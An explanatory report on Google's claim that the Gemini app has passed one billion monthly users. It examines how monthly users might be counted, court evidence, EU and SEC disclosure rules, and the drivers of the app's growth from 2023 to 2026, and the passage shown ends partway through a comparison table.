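# Google's Gemini app and its one billion monthly users

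## What Google announced and what the Gemini app is

The Gemini app is Google's AI assistant for consumers. People type or talk to it on a phone, a computer or a website, and it answers questions, makes pictures and carries out small tasks in other apps. On 11 August 2026, Google announced that more than one billion people use it every month. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, gave the news on X, calling Gemini "our fastest growing product ever" and the company's 14th to reach a billion users. Google published a short list of usage figures on its blog the same day. Josh Woodward, the vice president in charge of the Gemini app, wrote the post, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

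The main figures, in the wording of Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), are these:

- The Gemini app "has officially surpassed 1 billion monthly users".
- 63% of users "now talk directly to Gemini".
- "There are 100 million+ active users on iOS", the operating system of Apple's iPhone.
- "Gemini now generates 150 million+ images every day".

The rest of the post covers particular groups and habits. One in five interactions with Gemini Live, the app's mode for real-time spoken conversation, also uses the phone's camera or a shared screen. Of school-related requests, 38% include an attachment. "Busy parents" are 43% more likely to use voice for everyday tasks, though Google did not name the comparison group. Heavy users on Macs send prompts about twice as often as people do elsewhere. On Android phones, the app can carry out actions in more than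 40 other apps, such as booking a ride or reserving a table.

These numbers measure different things and are easy to confuse. The 63% is a share of users (what counts as talking is a separate question), the one in five is a share of interactions within a single mode, and the 38% is a share of requests on a single subject. Google gave no period for the iPhone figure. Li (2026), in *Gemini app hits 1 billion monthly users, Google teases what's next*, treats it as a tenth of the billion monthly users, which is the natural reading, but Google did not say so explicitly.

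Google's figure of 150 million images a day works out to about 4.5 billion in a 30-day month, or an average of four to five per monthly user. A small number of heavy users could account for most of them. The average also assumes that every image comes from the app, but Google attributed the images to "Gemini", a name it uses for more than the app.

### The app, the models and AI in Search

An AI model here means a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, images and other data to respond to what a user gives it. Google calls its main family of models Gemini and sells them in several sizes, with names such as Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro. The Gemini app is the product that people open, with a chat window, a microphone button, saved conversations and links to other apps. When someone sends a message, the app forwards it to one of the models and displays the result.

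Google can change the model without changing the app because the two are separate. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that from 9 October 2026, people with free accounts could use only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three models they had been able to choose from. Those who had been using either of the other two had to switch models, but they were still using the Gemini app.

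For example, a man with a dripping tap might open Gemini on his phone, start Gemini Live, point the camera at the tap and ask which part he needs to replace. He would then count as one of the app's monthly users.

People also use Gemini models without opening the app. For example, someone watching a long cooking video on YouTube can ask when the cook adds the eggs by typing the question into Ask YouTube, a feature that uses a Gemini model to answer questions about individual videos. Outside companies use the models through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, put this traffic at about 22 billion tokens a minute in July (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). By October it had grown to nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo. Token counts measure how much work the models do, but they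 can't be compared with a count of users because they don't show how many people are behind that work.

Google Search also has its own AI answers, called AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are short generated answers that appear above the usual links on a results page. Someone who types "how long to boil an egg" and reads the paragraph at the top has used one, perhaps unintentionally. AI Mode is closer to a conversation. A family planning a weekend in Lisbon with a toddler and no car can describe all of that in one query, then ask a follow-up question about hotels. Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports, from Pichai's comments in October, that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches.

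To users, the Gemini app and AI Mode are much alike. Both are conversational Google products, and they sometimes run on the same model. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, for example, paying subscribers could use it in either one. The products within Search are also becoming harder to tell apart. Pichai said in July that Google had brought AI Overviews and AI Mode together into "one seamless Search experience", and *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) describes AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional Search as becoming a single product.

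Google nevertheless reports their users separately. Pichai's July remarks, made three weeks before the billion-user announcement, contain a count for each of several products that use Gemini models or help people build with them:

| Product | What a person does with it | Google's count, July 2026 | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Chats with the assistant | 950 million | Month |
| AI Mode | Asks questions in Google Search | More than 1 billion | Month |
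| Ask YouTube | Asks about a video while watching it | More than 140 million | June 2026 |
| Gemini models, through APIs and developer tools | Builds software | More than 9 million developers | Month |
| Antigravity | Writes software with AI agents | More than 2.4 million | Week |

Adding up the rows would not give the number of people who use Google's AI, because one person can be counted in several rows. If the man with the tap also plans his holidays in AI Mode and uses Ask YouTube for questions about the videos he watches, he appears in three. Google has not published a figure for the overlap.

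The second row also seems to conflict with Pichai's description of the Gemini app as Google's fastest-growing product ever. AI Mode had already passed a billion monthly users in July, when the app had 950 million, even though Google introduced AI Mode in 2025, two years after it launched the assistant under the name Bard. The most likely explanation is that Google regards AI Mode as part of Search and not as a separate product, since Pichai discussed it under the heading of Search and gave the Gemini app its own heading. This is an inference, because Google has not said what it measured or which products it compared.

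### Monthly, weekly and daily users

A monthly active user (MAU) is a person or account that used a product at least once in a month. Someone who asked the Gemini app a single question in August counts the same as someone who used it every day that month. Weekly active users (WAU) and daily active users (DAU) are counted the same way over a week or a day. The monthly figure is the largest of the three and the daily figure the smallest, unless everyone uses the product every day, which makes them equal.

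An app's daily, weekly and monthly user counts can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical app has 100 users in a 30-day month. Ten open it every day, and the other 90 open it once each, spread evenly, so three of them use it on any given day. The app then has 13 daily users, 31 weekly users (the ten regulars and 21 of the others) and 100 monthly users. Its ratio of daily to monthly users (DAU/MAU), which analysts use as a rough measure of how often people come back, is 13%. If all 100 people opened the app every day, the monthly figure would still be 100, but the ratio would be 100%.

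The figure of a billion monthly users measures reach. All of those people might rely on the assistant every day, or a much smaller group might use it regularly while many others tried it once that month. A count of daily users would help distinguish these cases, but Google has given only rates of change. In July, Pichai said that the app's daily users had tripled in a year, and that the number of people making videos in the app each day had risen by 40% since May, when Google launched Omni, a model that generates video. He didn't give a starting number for either figure.

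The period also affects comparisons. OpenAI had said on 6 August that ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users, which is harder to reach than a billion monthly users. None of these definitions specifies what counts as "use", and Google has published nothing about this for the Gemini app.

### The other products with a billion users

Li and SiliconANGLE together name seven of the thirteen products that reached a billion users before Gemini: Search, Gmail, Android, Maps, Chrome, Play (the app store on Android phones) and YouTube.

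"User" cannot mean quite the same thing for all seven products. A person uses Search by typing a query, but uses Android by carrying a phone that runs it. The Gemini app falls between the two. Most of what people do with it requires a typed or spoken question, but Google also places it within reach in products that people already have. SiliconANGLE points to Android, Chrome, Search and Workspace, Google's office programs, and concludes that a meaningful share of the monthly users came to Gemini through a default setting rather than a download they had chosen. That conclusion seems fair, though the outlet gives no figure. Gmail and YouTube had no comparable family of billion-user products behind them when they started, which is one reason to be careful about reading "fastest growing" as a measure of how much people wanted the product.

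### Google in August 2026

The announcement came at an uneasy moment for Google's AI work. Six days earlier, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) had announced changes at Google DeepMind, the division that develops the Gemini models. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the division's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, was leaving to found a company, and Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the news. Google had also promised its new flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June but had still not released it on 11 August.

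Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* describes Google as having fallen behind rivals whose newer models were stronger, especially at writing computer code, with its audience remaining its main asset. The app kept growing while its best model was overdue, from 900 million monthly users in May to 950 million in July and a billion in August. This suggests that most people who use a free assistant are not waiting for the newest flagship model, or at least that a two-month delay does not put them off. The number of users therefore does not show whether the Gemini models are good or bad.

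### The figure in Alphabet's October results

Alphabet repeated the number on 28 October 2026, when it published its third-quarter results. In the earnings release, the company wrote that the Gemini app "has reached one billion users", without specifying monthly users, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Pichai's statement in the same form. But the investor presentation listed "1B+" monthly active users, as Rijo notes. A year earlier the figure had been 650 million.

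The October figure makes the August one slightly more credible, because companies are more careful with numbers in financial results than in social media posts. Shareholders can sue over misleading statements. But the October figure shows almost nothing about growth, since "1B+" is only a minimum, and the true count at the end of September could have been barely above a billion or well past it. Eleven weeks after the announcement, Alphabet had not published a higher number, and its results didn't include the app's daily users, paying subscribers or revenue.

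## How a monthly user is counted

Google has not published a definition of a monthly user of the Gemini app. Search Engine Journal (2026) checked the August blog post and Woodward's posts on X and found no explanation of how Google measured its numbers, over what period, or what makes someone a user. SiliconANGLE also reports that Google has not explained its definition. The most specific information comes from a Google executive's testimony in an American court case, which described part of the method used in 2024.

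When someone uses an online product, the company's servers log the time, the product, the type of action and an identifier for the account or device. To count monthly users from billions of these records, the company has to decide which actions qualify, which apps and websites to include, how to recognise one person on two devices, how to treat bots and people who haven't signed in, and which 30 days to cover. It then counts the distinct identifiers that remain. These decisions have no single correct answer, and each can change the total.

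### Which action qualifies

A strict rule would count only people who asked the app for something and received an answer, while a looser one would count anyone who opened it. On Android phones, the assistant can appear over whatever is on the screen, so the loosest plausible rule would count anyone who made it appear, even for a second.

Google has not said which rule it uses to count monthly users. The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* reports that the figure counts people who "open" the app or its web version, but gives no source for this.

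Search Engine Journal notes that Google described its earlier totals of 750 million and 950 million as "monthly active users" but used only "monthly users" in its August post. The change probably doesn't reflect a looser counting rule, since Alphabet's October investor presentation again used "monthly active users" for the same billion.

The court evidence is more useful. In 2020 the US government sued Google for monopolising internet search, and in 2025 a judge heard evidence on what Google should have to change. The US Department of Justice (2025) and the states suing alongside it then filed a summary of that evidence, which is one side's account rather than a ruling but cites the testimony line by line. Sissie Hsiao, Google's former head of Gemini, testified that people can start the Gemini app by holding down an Android phone's power button for several seconds or by saying "Hey Google".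 These shortcuts therefore open the Gemini app itself, not a separate assistant that Google might leave out of the count.

The same filing cites an October 2024 Google document on the plan to replace Google Assistant with Gemini on Android phones. Google thought the change could add millions of monthly users to the app (the public version omits the exact number). People used Google Assistant largely for short commands, such as setting an alarm or playing a song. If Google expected to gain monthly users by moving these people to Gemini, it presumably intended to count short commands as use. This is an inference from a two-year-old planning document, but it is the best available evidence on what counts.

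### Which apps and websites are included

News reports of the August announcement appear to disagree about who is counted. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Google's Gemini App Surpasses 1B Monthly Active Users* (2026), TechCrunch reported that the billion covers the standalone app and leaves out people who use Google's AI through other products. The news agency AFP, in a story carried by Hürriyet Daily News, wrote that Google based the figure on how many people use the Gemini app "across its ecosystem".

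The two descriptions may mean the same thing. The Gemini app is available on Android, iPhones, Macs and the web, and someone could reasonably call that an ecosystem. But AFP's wording could also include the Gemini buttons in Gmail and Chrome, which TechCrunch's wording seems to exclude. Neither report quotes Google on this point.

Google's own figures show that the Gemini app's monthly count leaves out at least some of the people who use Google's AI in Search. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), the text of Pichai's speech at the company's developer conference in May, reports over 2.5 billion monthly active users for AI Overviews. The Gemini app had fewer users at the time than either AI Overviews or AI Mode. Its count most likely leaves out everyone who uses Google's AI only in Search.

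This argument doesn't work for Gmail, Docs or Chrome, because Google has not published user counts for Gemini in those products. In *How Google Got Its Groove Back and Edged Ahead of OpenAI*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wondered whether using Gemini in Docs or Gmail made someone a "Gemini user". A reader pointed him to Alphabet's earnings release for the third quarter of 2025, which attributes the 650 million users reported then to "the Gemini App". Willison concluded that the figure presumably covers the Android and iPhone apps and visits to gemini.google.com. This is the most natural reading of the name and agrees with TechCrunch's, but Google has not confirmed it.

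The total can vary enormously depending on which products a company counts. Meta has also claimed a billion monthly users for its assistant, Meta AI. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* attributes that total largely to the assistant's presence inside WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Google could have announced more than 2.5 billion users in May if it had counted everyone who used a Gemini model in any of its products. It reported the app separately instead, which counts in favour of the August figure.

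The boundary between the app and other products can still move. The Justice Department's filing describes a Google presentation on possibly adding a permanent Gemini button to Search, partly to raise the app's number of daily users. A Search user who pressed the button could also become a user of the Gemini app without ever looking for it.

### How accounts and devices become people

The filing reports a figure for the app's "unique daily active users" in October 2024. It cites Hsiao's testimony that "unique" meant users who had logged into their Google account through the Gemini app, so Google was counting accounts at that time.

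Someone who uses Gemini on a phone and a laptop with the same account counts once. A teacher who uses both a school account and a personal one counts twice, unless Google can link the two, and it has not said whether it can. Three children who share their mother's account count as one user.

Signing in was also compulsory in 2024. According to the filing, the app had been open only to signed-in users "until recently", but by the time of the trial people could use it without an account. Google would have needed a new rule for counting them, and it has not published one. It could exclude them, which would make the count too low. Or it could identify them by cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser to recognise it later. This would tend to make the count too high, because a cookie identifies a browser rather than a person. A student who uses Gemini on a library computer, on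 a phone and again after clearing the phone's cookies could be counted as three users.

A change in how Google counts users would affect comparisons over time. If Google began counting signed-out browsers in 2025, part of the growth since then came from the new rule. There is no evidence that it did, but nobody outside the company can check without a published method.

Bots could also inflate the count. A program can open the Gemini website and send it questions, for example to collect answers without paying for the API. Requiring an account makes this harder, because someone has to create and maintain the accounts. Without that requirement, a bot that deletes its cookies after every question could look like thousands of different visitors. Google has not said how it detects bot traffic or whether it removes it from the count.

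### Which 30 days

A "monthly" figure can cover a calendar month, or the 28 or 30 days before a chosen date. A company can also average several months. Google has not said which method it uses for the Gemini app.

The US Department of Justice has published another document from the court case, an internal Google update on the app's progress from the autumn of 2024, with most of the numbers removed. One heading is "MAU as of 10/12". Since 12 October is not the end of a month, Google's staff were probably using a rolling count, which covers the previous 28 or 30 days and can be updated daily. The public figures may come from the same count, though the document doesn't show this.

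With a rolling count, a company can announce a billion monthly users soon after the day its app passes that number, even if the count falls back below it the following week. This matters for a product with seasonal use, and the same update attributes some of the growth in daily users at the time to students going back to school.

### The unclear cases

Some everyday uses of Gemini fall between the possible rules:

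- A cook says "Hey Google, set a timer for ten minutes" and does nothing else with Gemini all month. Google probably counts the cook, given what it expected to gain from Google Assistant's users. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot claims 350 million users* presumed the opposite about Google's count in early 2025, namely that it left out voice input on Android phones. Hsiao's testimony makes that doubtful, at least for phones that had already switched to Gemini.
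- Someone holds the power button down by mistake, sees the assistant appear and closes it. This person is a user only if opening the app is enough. Because the button has to stay down for several seconds, such accidents are probably rarer than an ordinary mistaken tap, but among billions of Android phones even a rare accident could add many users.
- An office worker asks the Gemini panel in Gmail to summarise a long email thread. The panel belongs to Gmail, so a count of the Gemini app's users should leave this person out.
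- Someone reading a long article in Chrome presses the Gemini button and asks for the main points. This is harder to classify than the Gmail panel, because what opens looks and works much like the app.
- A driver asks for directions through a car's screen, or a runner asks a watch about the weather. The device makes no difference if the same person also uses Gemini on a phone with the same account, since an account counts once. It matters only for people who talk to Gemini through the car or watch and nowhere else.

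### Ten people in one month

This invented example shows how much these rules can matter. Ten people each have one Google account, and the month has 30 days.

| Person | What they do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Amara | Asks the Gemini app questions | Every day |
| Bilal | Gets help with homework in the app | Days 2, 9, 16, 23 and 30 |
| Chloe | Makes a birthday picture in the app | Day 26 |
| Dev | Talks to Gemini Live | Days 5 and 27 |
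| Elif | Asks the app one question | Day 1 |
| Farid | Asks the app for a recipe | Day 12 |
| Grace | Sets a kitchen timer by voice | Every day |
| Hugo | Opens the assistant by accident and closes it | Day 30 |
| Ines | Uses the Gemini panel in Gmail | Day 25 |
| Jonas | Asks a question in AI Mode | Day 20 |

Suppose the company counts its users at the end of day 30. It starts with a strict rule that covers only questions, conversations and pictures in the app, then loosens the rule one step at a time.

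| What counts as use | Daily users (day 30) | Weekly users (days 24–30) | Monthly users (days 1–30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, conversations and pictures in the app | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| The same, plus short voice commands | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| The same, plus any opening of the app | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| The same, plus Gemini panels in other products | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Under the strict rule, the company can truthfully report two, four or six users, depending on the period. Switching from the strictest rule to the loosest raises the monthly count by half and doubles the daily count, even though nobody's behavior has changed. Jonas is never in the total because Google counts AI Mode separately.

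The other decisions also change the total. If Dev used his personal account on day 5 and his work account on day 27, he would count twice, and the strict monthly total would be seven. If the company counted the last 28 days instead of 30, Elif's question on day 1 would fall outside the period, and the total would be five.

Google has not published how many people resemble Grace, Hugo or Ines, so the example can't show how much Google's one billion figure would change under a different rule.

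### How the EU and Meta define a user

There are published definitions for comparable products. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 European Union law that puts extra obligations on the largest online platforms, has an annex on how companies should count their users, including an entry on virtual assistants. Meta defined Facebook's monthly active users in its annual report for 2023, among other years. The table compares both with what Google has disclosed.

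| | Gemini app | EU rule for virtual assistants | Facebook, Meta's 2023 annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying action | Not disclosed | Engaging with the assistant in any way, such as activating it, asking it a question or controlling a smart home device | Visiting Facebook, or using Messenger |
| Who counts | Signed-in accounts in 2024; not disclosed since | Unique users, preferably from sign-in data, with a further count that includes signed-out users | Registered users who are logged in |
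| Period | Not disclosed | A month, averaged over most of the financial year | The 30 days before the measurement date |

Both published definitions require little of a user. Under the EU rule, activating an assistant is enough, so Grace's timer would certainly count, and Hugo's mistake would too if the rule is read literally. Facebook's rule requires only a visit. If Google counts everyone who opens the Gemini app, the billion is no looser than the figures other companies have reported for years.

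The EU rule is stricter about the period and about duplicates. Averaging over most of a year keeps one unusual month from deciding the result, whereas a milestone announcement can rest on a product's best 30 days. The annex gives priority to sign-in data because it carries the least risk of counting one person twice. If people can also use a service without signing in, the company must supply a second count that includes them, which it can base on cookies or internet addresses. Two such counts for the Gemini app would show how much signed-out use contributes to the billion.

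Meta has published estimates that duplicate accounts made up roughly a tenth of Facebook's monthly users worldwide, and false accounts a few percent more. Facebook had about three billion monthly users at the time, so the duplicates alone came to around 300 million. Google has published no estimate of duplicates for the Gemini app. The rate could be higher than Facebook's, because Facebook allows each person only one personal account, while Google lets people have several and many employers and schools give them another. It could also be lower, because people have less reason to talk to an assistant from two accounts than to keep two social profiles.

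### Whether American rules require an explanation

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, has dealt with user counts directly. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition*, issued in January 2020, includes daily and monthly active users in its list of example metrics. When a company gives a figure of this kind, the SEC generally expects three things to come with it:

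- "A clear definition of the metric and how it is calculated".
- The reasons why the metric is useful to investors.
- An account of how managers use it to run the business.

The company should also consider whether the figure depends on estimates or assumptions that investors need to know about. If it changes its method, it should consider disclosing any material information about what changed, why, and how the change affected the numbers. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If the change is large enough, the company may need to recalculate its earlier figures. These considerations would apply to a switch from counting only signed-in accounts to counting browsers as well.

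The guidance applies to management's discussion and analysis, the part of a company's official reports in which executives explain the results to investors. It does not directly cover earnings releases, the separate press releases that announce a quarter's results. Alphabet has repeatedly put Gemini's user count in these releases. It reported 650 million in October 2025, over 750 million for the following quarter (Ammon News, *Google's Gemini app has surpassed 750M monthly active users*), and one billion in October 2026. vLex's *SEC Issues Guidance On Disclosure Of Key Performance Indicators*, a legal commentary, notes that companies "may want to take the guidance into account in other contexts as well", but this is advice, not a requirement.

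American law still forbids Alphabet to mislead investors about material facts in any public statement, including press releases and posts on X. But leaving a term undefined doesn't by itself make a figure misleading. Someone who challenged the one billion figure would have to show that it gave a false impression and that it mattered to investors. Alphabet could reply that it earns most of its money from advertising and that the Gemini app's user count has little effect on the company's value.

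The SEC's guidance would apply if Alphabet used the same figure in management's discussion and analysis. Even then, Alphabet would not automatically have to publish a definition, because the SEC's expectations depend on "the facts and circumstances" of each case.

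## Growth from 2023 to one billion

Google has not published a definition of a monthly user, so nobody outside the company can chart the Gemini app's growth exactly. Ten figures from a two-year period are public: two came out in an American court, and Google announced the other eight. They show that the app grew from 90 million monthly users in October 2024 to one billion in August 2026. The assistant is older than these figures and had a different name for its first year.

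### From Bard to Gemini

Google announced the assistant as Bard on 6 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an advertisement for the launch, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which astronomers had taken with another telescope in 2004. On 21 March Google opened a waiting list for people in the US and Britain, and in May it dropped the list and made Bard available in more than 180 countries and territories. Bard was a website and had no phone app of its own.

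At first, Gemini was only the name of a family of models. Google released the first of them on 6 December 2023 and started using one in its assistant, Bard, the same day. On 8 February 2024, Google renamed the assistant Gemini and released an Android app, starting in the US. iPhone owners could use it through a tab in Google's search app, and got a separate Gemini app on 14 November 2024.

Press accounts often confuse these dates. Gizmodo's *Google Gemini Just Hit One Billion Monthly Users in Record Speed* puts the change of name in December 2023 and the standalone app in November 2024. December 2023 is when the Gemini models launched, and November 2024 is when the app reached iPhones, nine months after Android. Counting from a later date makes Gemini's growth look faster.

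### The monthly figures

Google kept the early user numbers private until it had to produce them in the antitrust case over Google Search. According to Schoon's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*, a slide showed 350 million monthly users in March 2025, and the same hearing revealed a figure of 90 million for October 2024.

Google began publishing the count itself in May 2025, when Pichai announced over 400 million monthly users at the company's developer conference (*Google I/O 2025*, 2025). He reported 450 million on the July earnings call, and in October he told investors that the app had over 650 million (Pichai, 2025). In February 2026, he reported over 750 million (*Q4 earnings call*, 2026). His April remarks on the following quarter's results included no monthly count for the app.

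The last column of the table shows the average number of users the app gained per month since the previous figure. These averages are based on the figures as reported and rounded to the nearest five million.

| Date | Monthly users | Source | Average monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | Court hearing, in Schoon | – |
| March 2025 | 350 million | Court slide, in Schoon | 50 million |
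| 20 May 2025 | Over 400 million | Pichai, developer conference | 25 million |
| July 2025 | Over 450 million | Pichai, earnings call | 25 million |
| 29 October 2025 | Over 650 million | Pichai, earnings call | 60 million |
| February 2026 | Over 750 million | Pichai, earnings call | 30 million |
| 19 May 2026 | Over 900 million | Google, developer conference | 45 million |
| 22 July 2026 | 950 million | Pichai, earnings call | 25 million |
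| 11 August 2026 | Over 1 billion | Google, blog post | 75 million |
| 28 October 2026 | 1 billion or more | Investor presentation, in Rijo | Unknown |

Some news reports give the wrong date for the 900 million figure. SiliconANGLE, for example, places it at "Google I/O in June", but the conference opened on 19 May, and Cai (2026) reported the figure that day. A mid-June date would halve the time between this figure and the July one, making the app's growth over that period appear twice as fast.

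### How fast the app grew

Monthly users rose from 400 million to 900 million between May 2025 and May 2026, a 2.25-fold increase equivalent to steady growth of about 7% a month. They rose from 650 million to one billion between October 2025 and October 2026, which Rijo calculates as a 54% increase.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Every figure since May 2025 has been a multiple of 50 million, usually with "over" or a plus sign attached. EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) notes that the August announcement gave a threshold without showing how far the app had passed it. The same applies to the starting figures. If Google always reports the last multiple of 50 million that the app has passed, the true count in October 2025 was between 650 and 700 million. Growth over the following year could then have been as low as 43%, or higher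 than 54%, because "1B+" has no upper limit. For the year to May 2026, the same reasoning gives a rise of between 2 and 2.4 times.

Even with this uncertainty, percentage growth has clearly slowed. The count rose about sevenfold in the year to October 2025 and by roughly half in the year after that. The absolute increase fell less sharply, from about 560 million users in the first year to around 350 million in the second.

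The largest number in the table's last column, 75 million a month, is the least reliable. It comes from the 20 days from 22 July to 11 August 2026, when the user count apparently rose by 50 million. That would be 2.5 million a day, about three times the pace of the previous two months.

The 950 million figure that Pichai gave in July may have been several weeks old. He was presenting results for the quarter that ended on 30 June, and if the figure dated from then, the app had six weeks to gain the remaining 50 million, which alone would halve the apparent pace. Rounding could reduce the pace much further, because an app with 985 million users in July might still appear in an earnings presentation as "950M" and would need only 15 million more to reach a billion. The two announcements were also timed differently, since a company schedules an earnings call months ahead but can announce a milestone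 as soon as it reaches one.

A longer period is less affected by these problems. In the twelve weeks from 19 May to 11 August, the app gained about 100 million users, or some 35 million a month. Over the previous year it had gained an average of just over 40 million a month. Google's figures don't support Gizmodo's statement in August that Gemini's growth "seems to be accelerating".

### The effect of Nano Banana

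Google added an image model called Nano Banana to the Gemini app on 26 August 2025. Users could upload a photograph, type an instruction such as "put me in a red coat", and get back an altered picture in which the face was still recognisable. People used it to turn photos of themselves and their pets into pictures of toy figurines, which spread widely on social media.

The app gained 200 million monthly users between July and October 2025, the largest increase between consecutive figures Google has announced. Nano Banana appeared about a third of the way through that period. Pichai called the model a "viral sensation" in his October remarks, and Google described it the following May as "a breakout star this past year". Neither statement includes the number of users it brought to the app.

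The best evidence that Nano Banana drove growth comes from the first weeks after its release. On 8 September, Woodward, the head of the Gemini app, said that 23 million people had used the app for the first time since the launch. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, estimated 12.6 million downloads in roughly the first half of September, compared with 8.7 million in all of August, so daily downloads had about tripled. Such a sudden jump, just after the release of a feature that people were sharing publicly, is hard to explain without Nano Banana.

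It is much harder to say how much of the 200 million came from Nano Banana. If people had kept trying the app at the rate Woodward described until the end of October, about 110 million would have tried it, a little over half of the increase. But some of them would have come anyway, since the app was already gaining users before August. Others probably made one figurine and never returned, so they would have dropped out of the monthly count after a few weeks. On the other hand, the rate may have risen after 8 September as the pictures spread. The calculation shows only that Nano Banana could plausibly account for a large part of the increase.

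Gemini's monthly users grew about 30% from August to November 2025, according to Sensor Tower, a research firm that estimates app use from a sample of devices. Google's figures show 44% growth from July to October. The periods differ, so the two numbers need not agree, but the outside estimate makes it unlikely that Google's increase came mainly from a change in how it counted users. Sensor Tower's period also includes the last two weeks of November, after Google released Gemini 3, so its estimate can't separate the effects of the two models.

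Pichai said in October that queries in the app had tripled since the second quarter. The number of users had risen by less than half, so the average user was sending about twice as many queries as before. One would expect this from people editing pictures, who often need several attempts to get the result they want.

Image totals are less useful for measuring the app's growth. Glitchwire (2026) reports that the original Nano Banana model had produced five billion images by mid-October 2025, or about 100 million a day, and Google's total had passed 50 billion by May 2026. But the later total covers all the Nano Banana models, which outside developers can use in their own software, so it includes images made by people who have never opened the Gemini app.

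Pichai (2026) said in *Q1 2026 earnings call* that Nano Banana 2 had reached a billion images in nearly half the time its predecessor took. The app's larger audience, rather than growing enthusiasm for making images, could explain most of the difference. The audience grew by about two thirds between July 2025 and February 2026. If each user had kept making images at the same rate, Nano Banana 2 would have needed only 60% of the time its predecessor took.

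### What else happened in those months

Nano Banana coincided with several other changes in the autumn of 2025. Google launched its Pixel 10 phones in August and built Gemini more deeply into its Chrome browser during the same quarter. It was also giving students free subscriptions and replacing Google Assistant with Gemini on more devices. Schools and universities in many countries reopened after the summer.

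The previous autumn provides a rough comparison. In the internal notes from October 2024 that the US Department of Justice published, Google's staff recorded that the app's daily users had doubled in less than four months. They mentioned the return to school and "broad overall growth across all sectors", and attributed a large share of the increase to Indonesia, India and the Philippines. Google was already moving people from Google Assistant to Gemini in Indonesia and the Philippines. The app could evidently grow quickly in the autumn without a viral image model, though it was much smaller then, which made doubling easier.

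Growth over the following winter supports the same conclusion. Between October 2024 and March 2025, before Nano Banana or Gemini 3 existed, the app gained about 50 million monthly users a month, not far below the 60 million of the Nano Banana period. The iPhone app, released in November 2024, may explain part of this growth, but it cannot explain most of it if only about 100 million people were using Gemini on iPhones as late as August 2026.

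Nano Banana almost certainly brought in tens of millions of users, but it is unclear whether it brought in more than a hundred million. The app was gaining 25 million users a month in early summer and 60 million a month afterwards. Over the 14 weeks between the two announcements, that difference adds up to about 120 million users. Crediting Nano Banana with all of them assumes that growth would otherwise have stayed at its early-summer rate, which is doubtful given what happened in 2024.

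### The effect of Gemini 3

Google released the Gemini 3 family of models on 18 November 2025. In February, Pichai referred to "the launch of Gemini 3 in December", according to Google's own transcript. Business Chief's *How CEO Sundar Pichai Is Strengthening Google Around AI* quotes this mistake but correctly places the launch in mid-November. Either date puts the launch between the app's October and February figures.

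The monthly count rose by 100 million between those two figures, or about 30 million a month, half the pace of the preceding months. If Gemini 3 attracted many new people, they did not make up for the slowdown after the excitement over Nano Banana ended. Growth then picked up to about 45 million a month between February and May 2026, when Gemini 3 was no longer new.

There is better evidence that Gemini 3 increased use per person than that it increased the number of users. Pichai said that Google was seeing "significantly higher engagement per user, especially since the launch", but he gave no number and did not define engagement. He also said that Gemini 3 Pro, the larger version, had processed three times as many tokens a day as its predecessor, 2.5 Pro. But token counts don't measure how many people use the app, and a model that reasons longer before answering will process more tokens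 for the same question.

Gemini 3 changed how people in the industry saw Google. Cai wrote that the update "helped it regain ground in the AI race", and Gizmodo links the model's reception to reports that OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in December. A better reputation can bring in users over time, as people read about a model or hear of it from a colleague. This growth would be spread over many months, and the monthly totals would not show it separately from the effects of everything else Google was doing.

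In January 2026, Google added Personal Intelligence, a feature that tailors answers to each user. By late April it had also released Nano Banana 2 and Lyria 3, a model that composes music. People had made over 150 million songs with Lyria 3 by then, according to Pichai. Any of these releases, or Gemini 3, might have attracted new users.

Better evidence would come from comparing people who had a new model with similar people who did not. For instance, if Google had released Nano Banana in Brazil a month before Mexico, and the app had grown faster in Brazil during that month, the difference would be a fair estimate of the model's effect. Google can also make this comparison by giving a feature to a random selection of users. It was measuring test results in 2024, and the internal notes from that year include a conversion rate for one way of moving people from Google Assistant to Gemini. It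 has not published any such comparison for Nano Banana or Gemini 3.

### Whether Gemini is Google's fastest-growing product

Google said in a blog post that passing a billion monthly users made the Gemini app "the fastest-growing product in Google's history". The wording suggests that Google measured how long products took to reach a billion users. Google did not say what start date it used for Gemini.

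The table shows the results for three possible starting dates and for five other Google products and features. It doesn't have exact dates for when AI Mode and AI Overviews passed a billion, so it uses the day Google reported a figure above a billion for each.

| Product and starting point | Start | Google reports a billion or more | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app, from Bard's opening | March 2023 | August 2026 | 41 months |
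| Gemini app, from the new name and Android app | February 2024 | August 2026 | 30 months |
| Gemini app, from the iPhone app | November 2024 | August 2026 | 21 months |
| AI Overviews, from the US launch | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 months or less |
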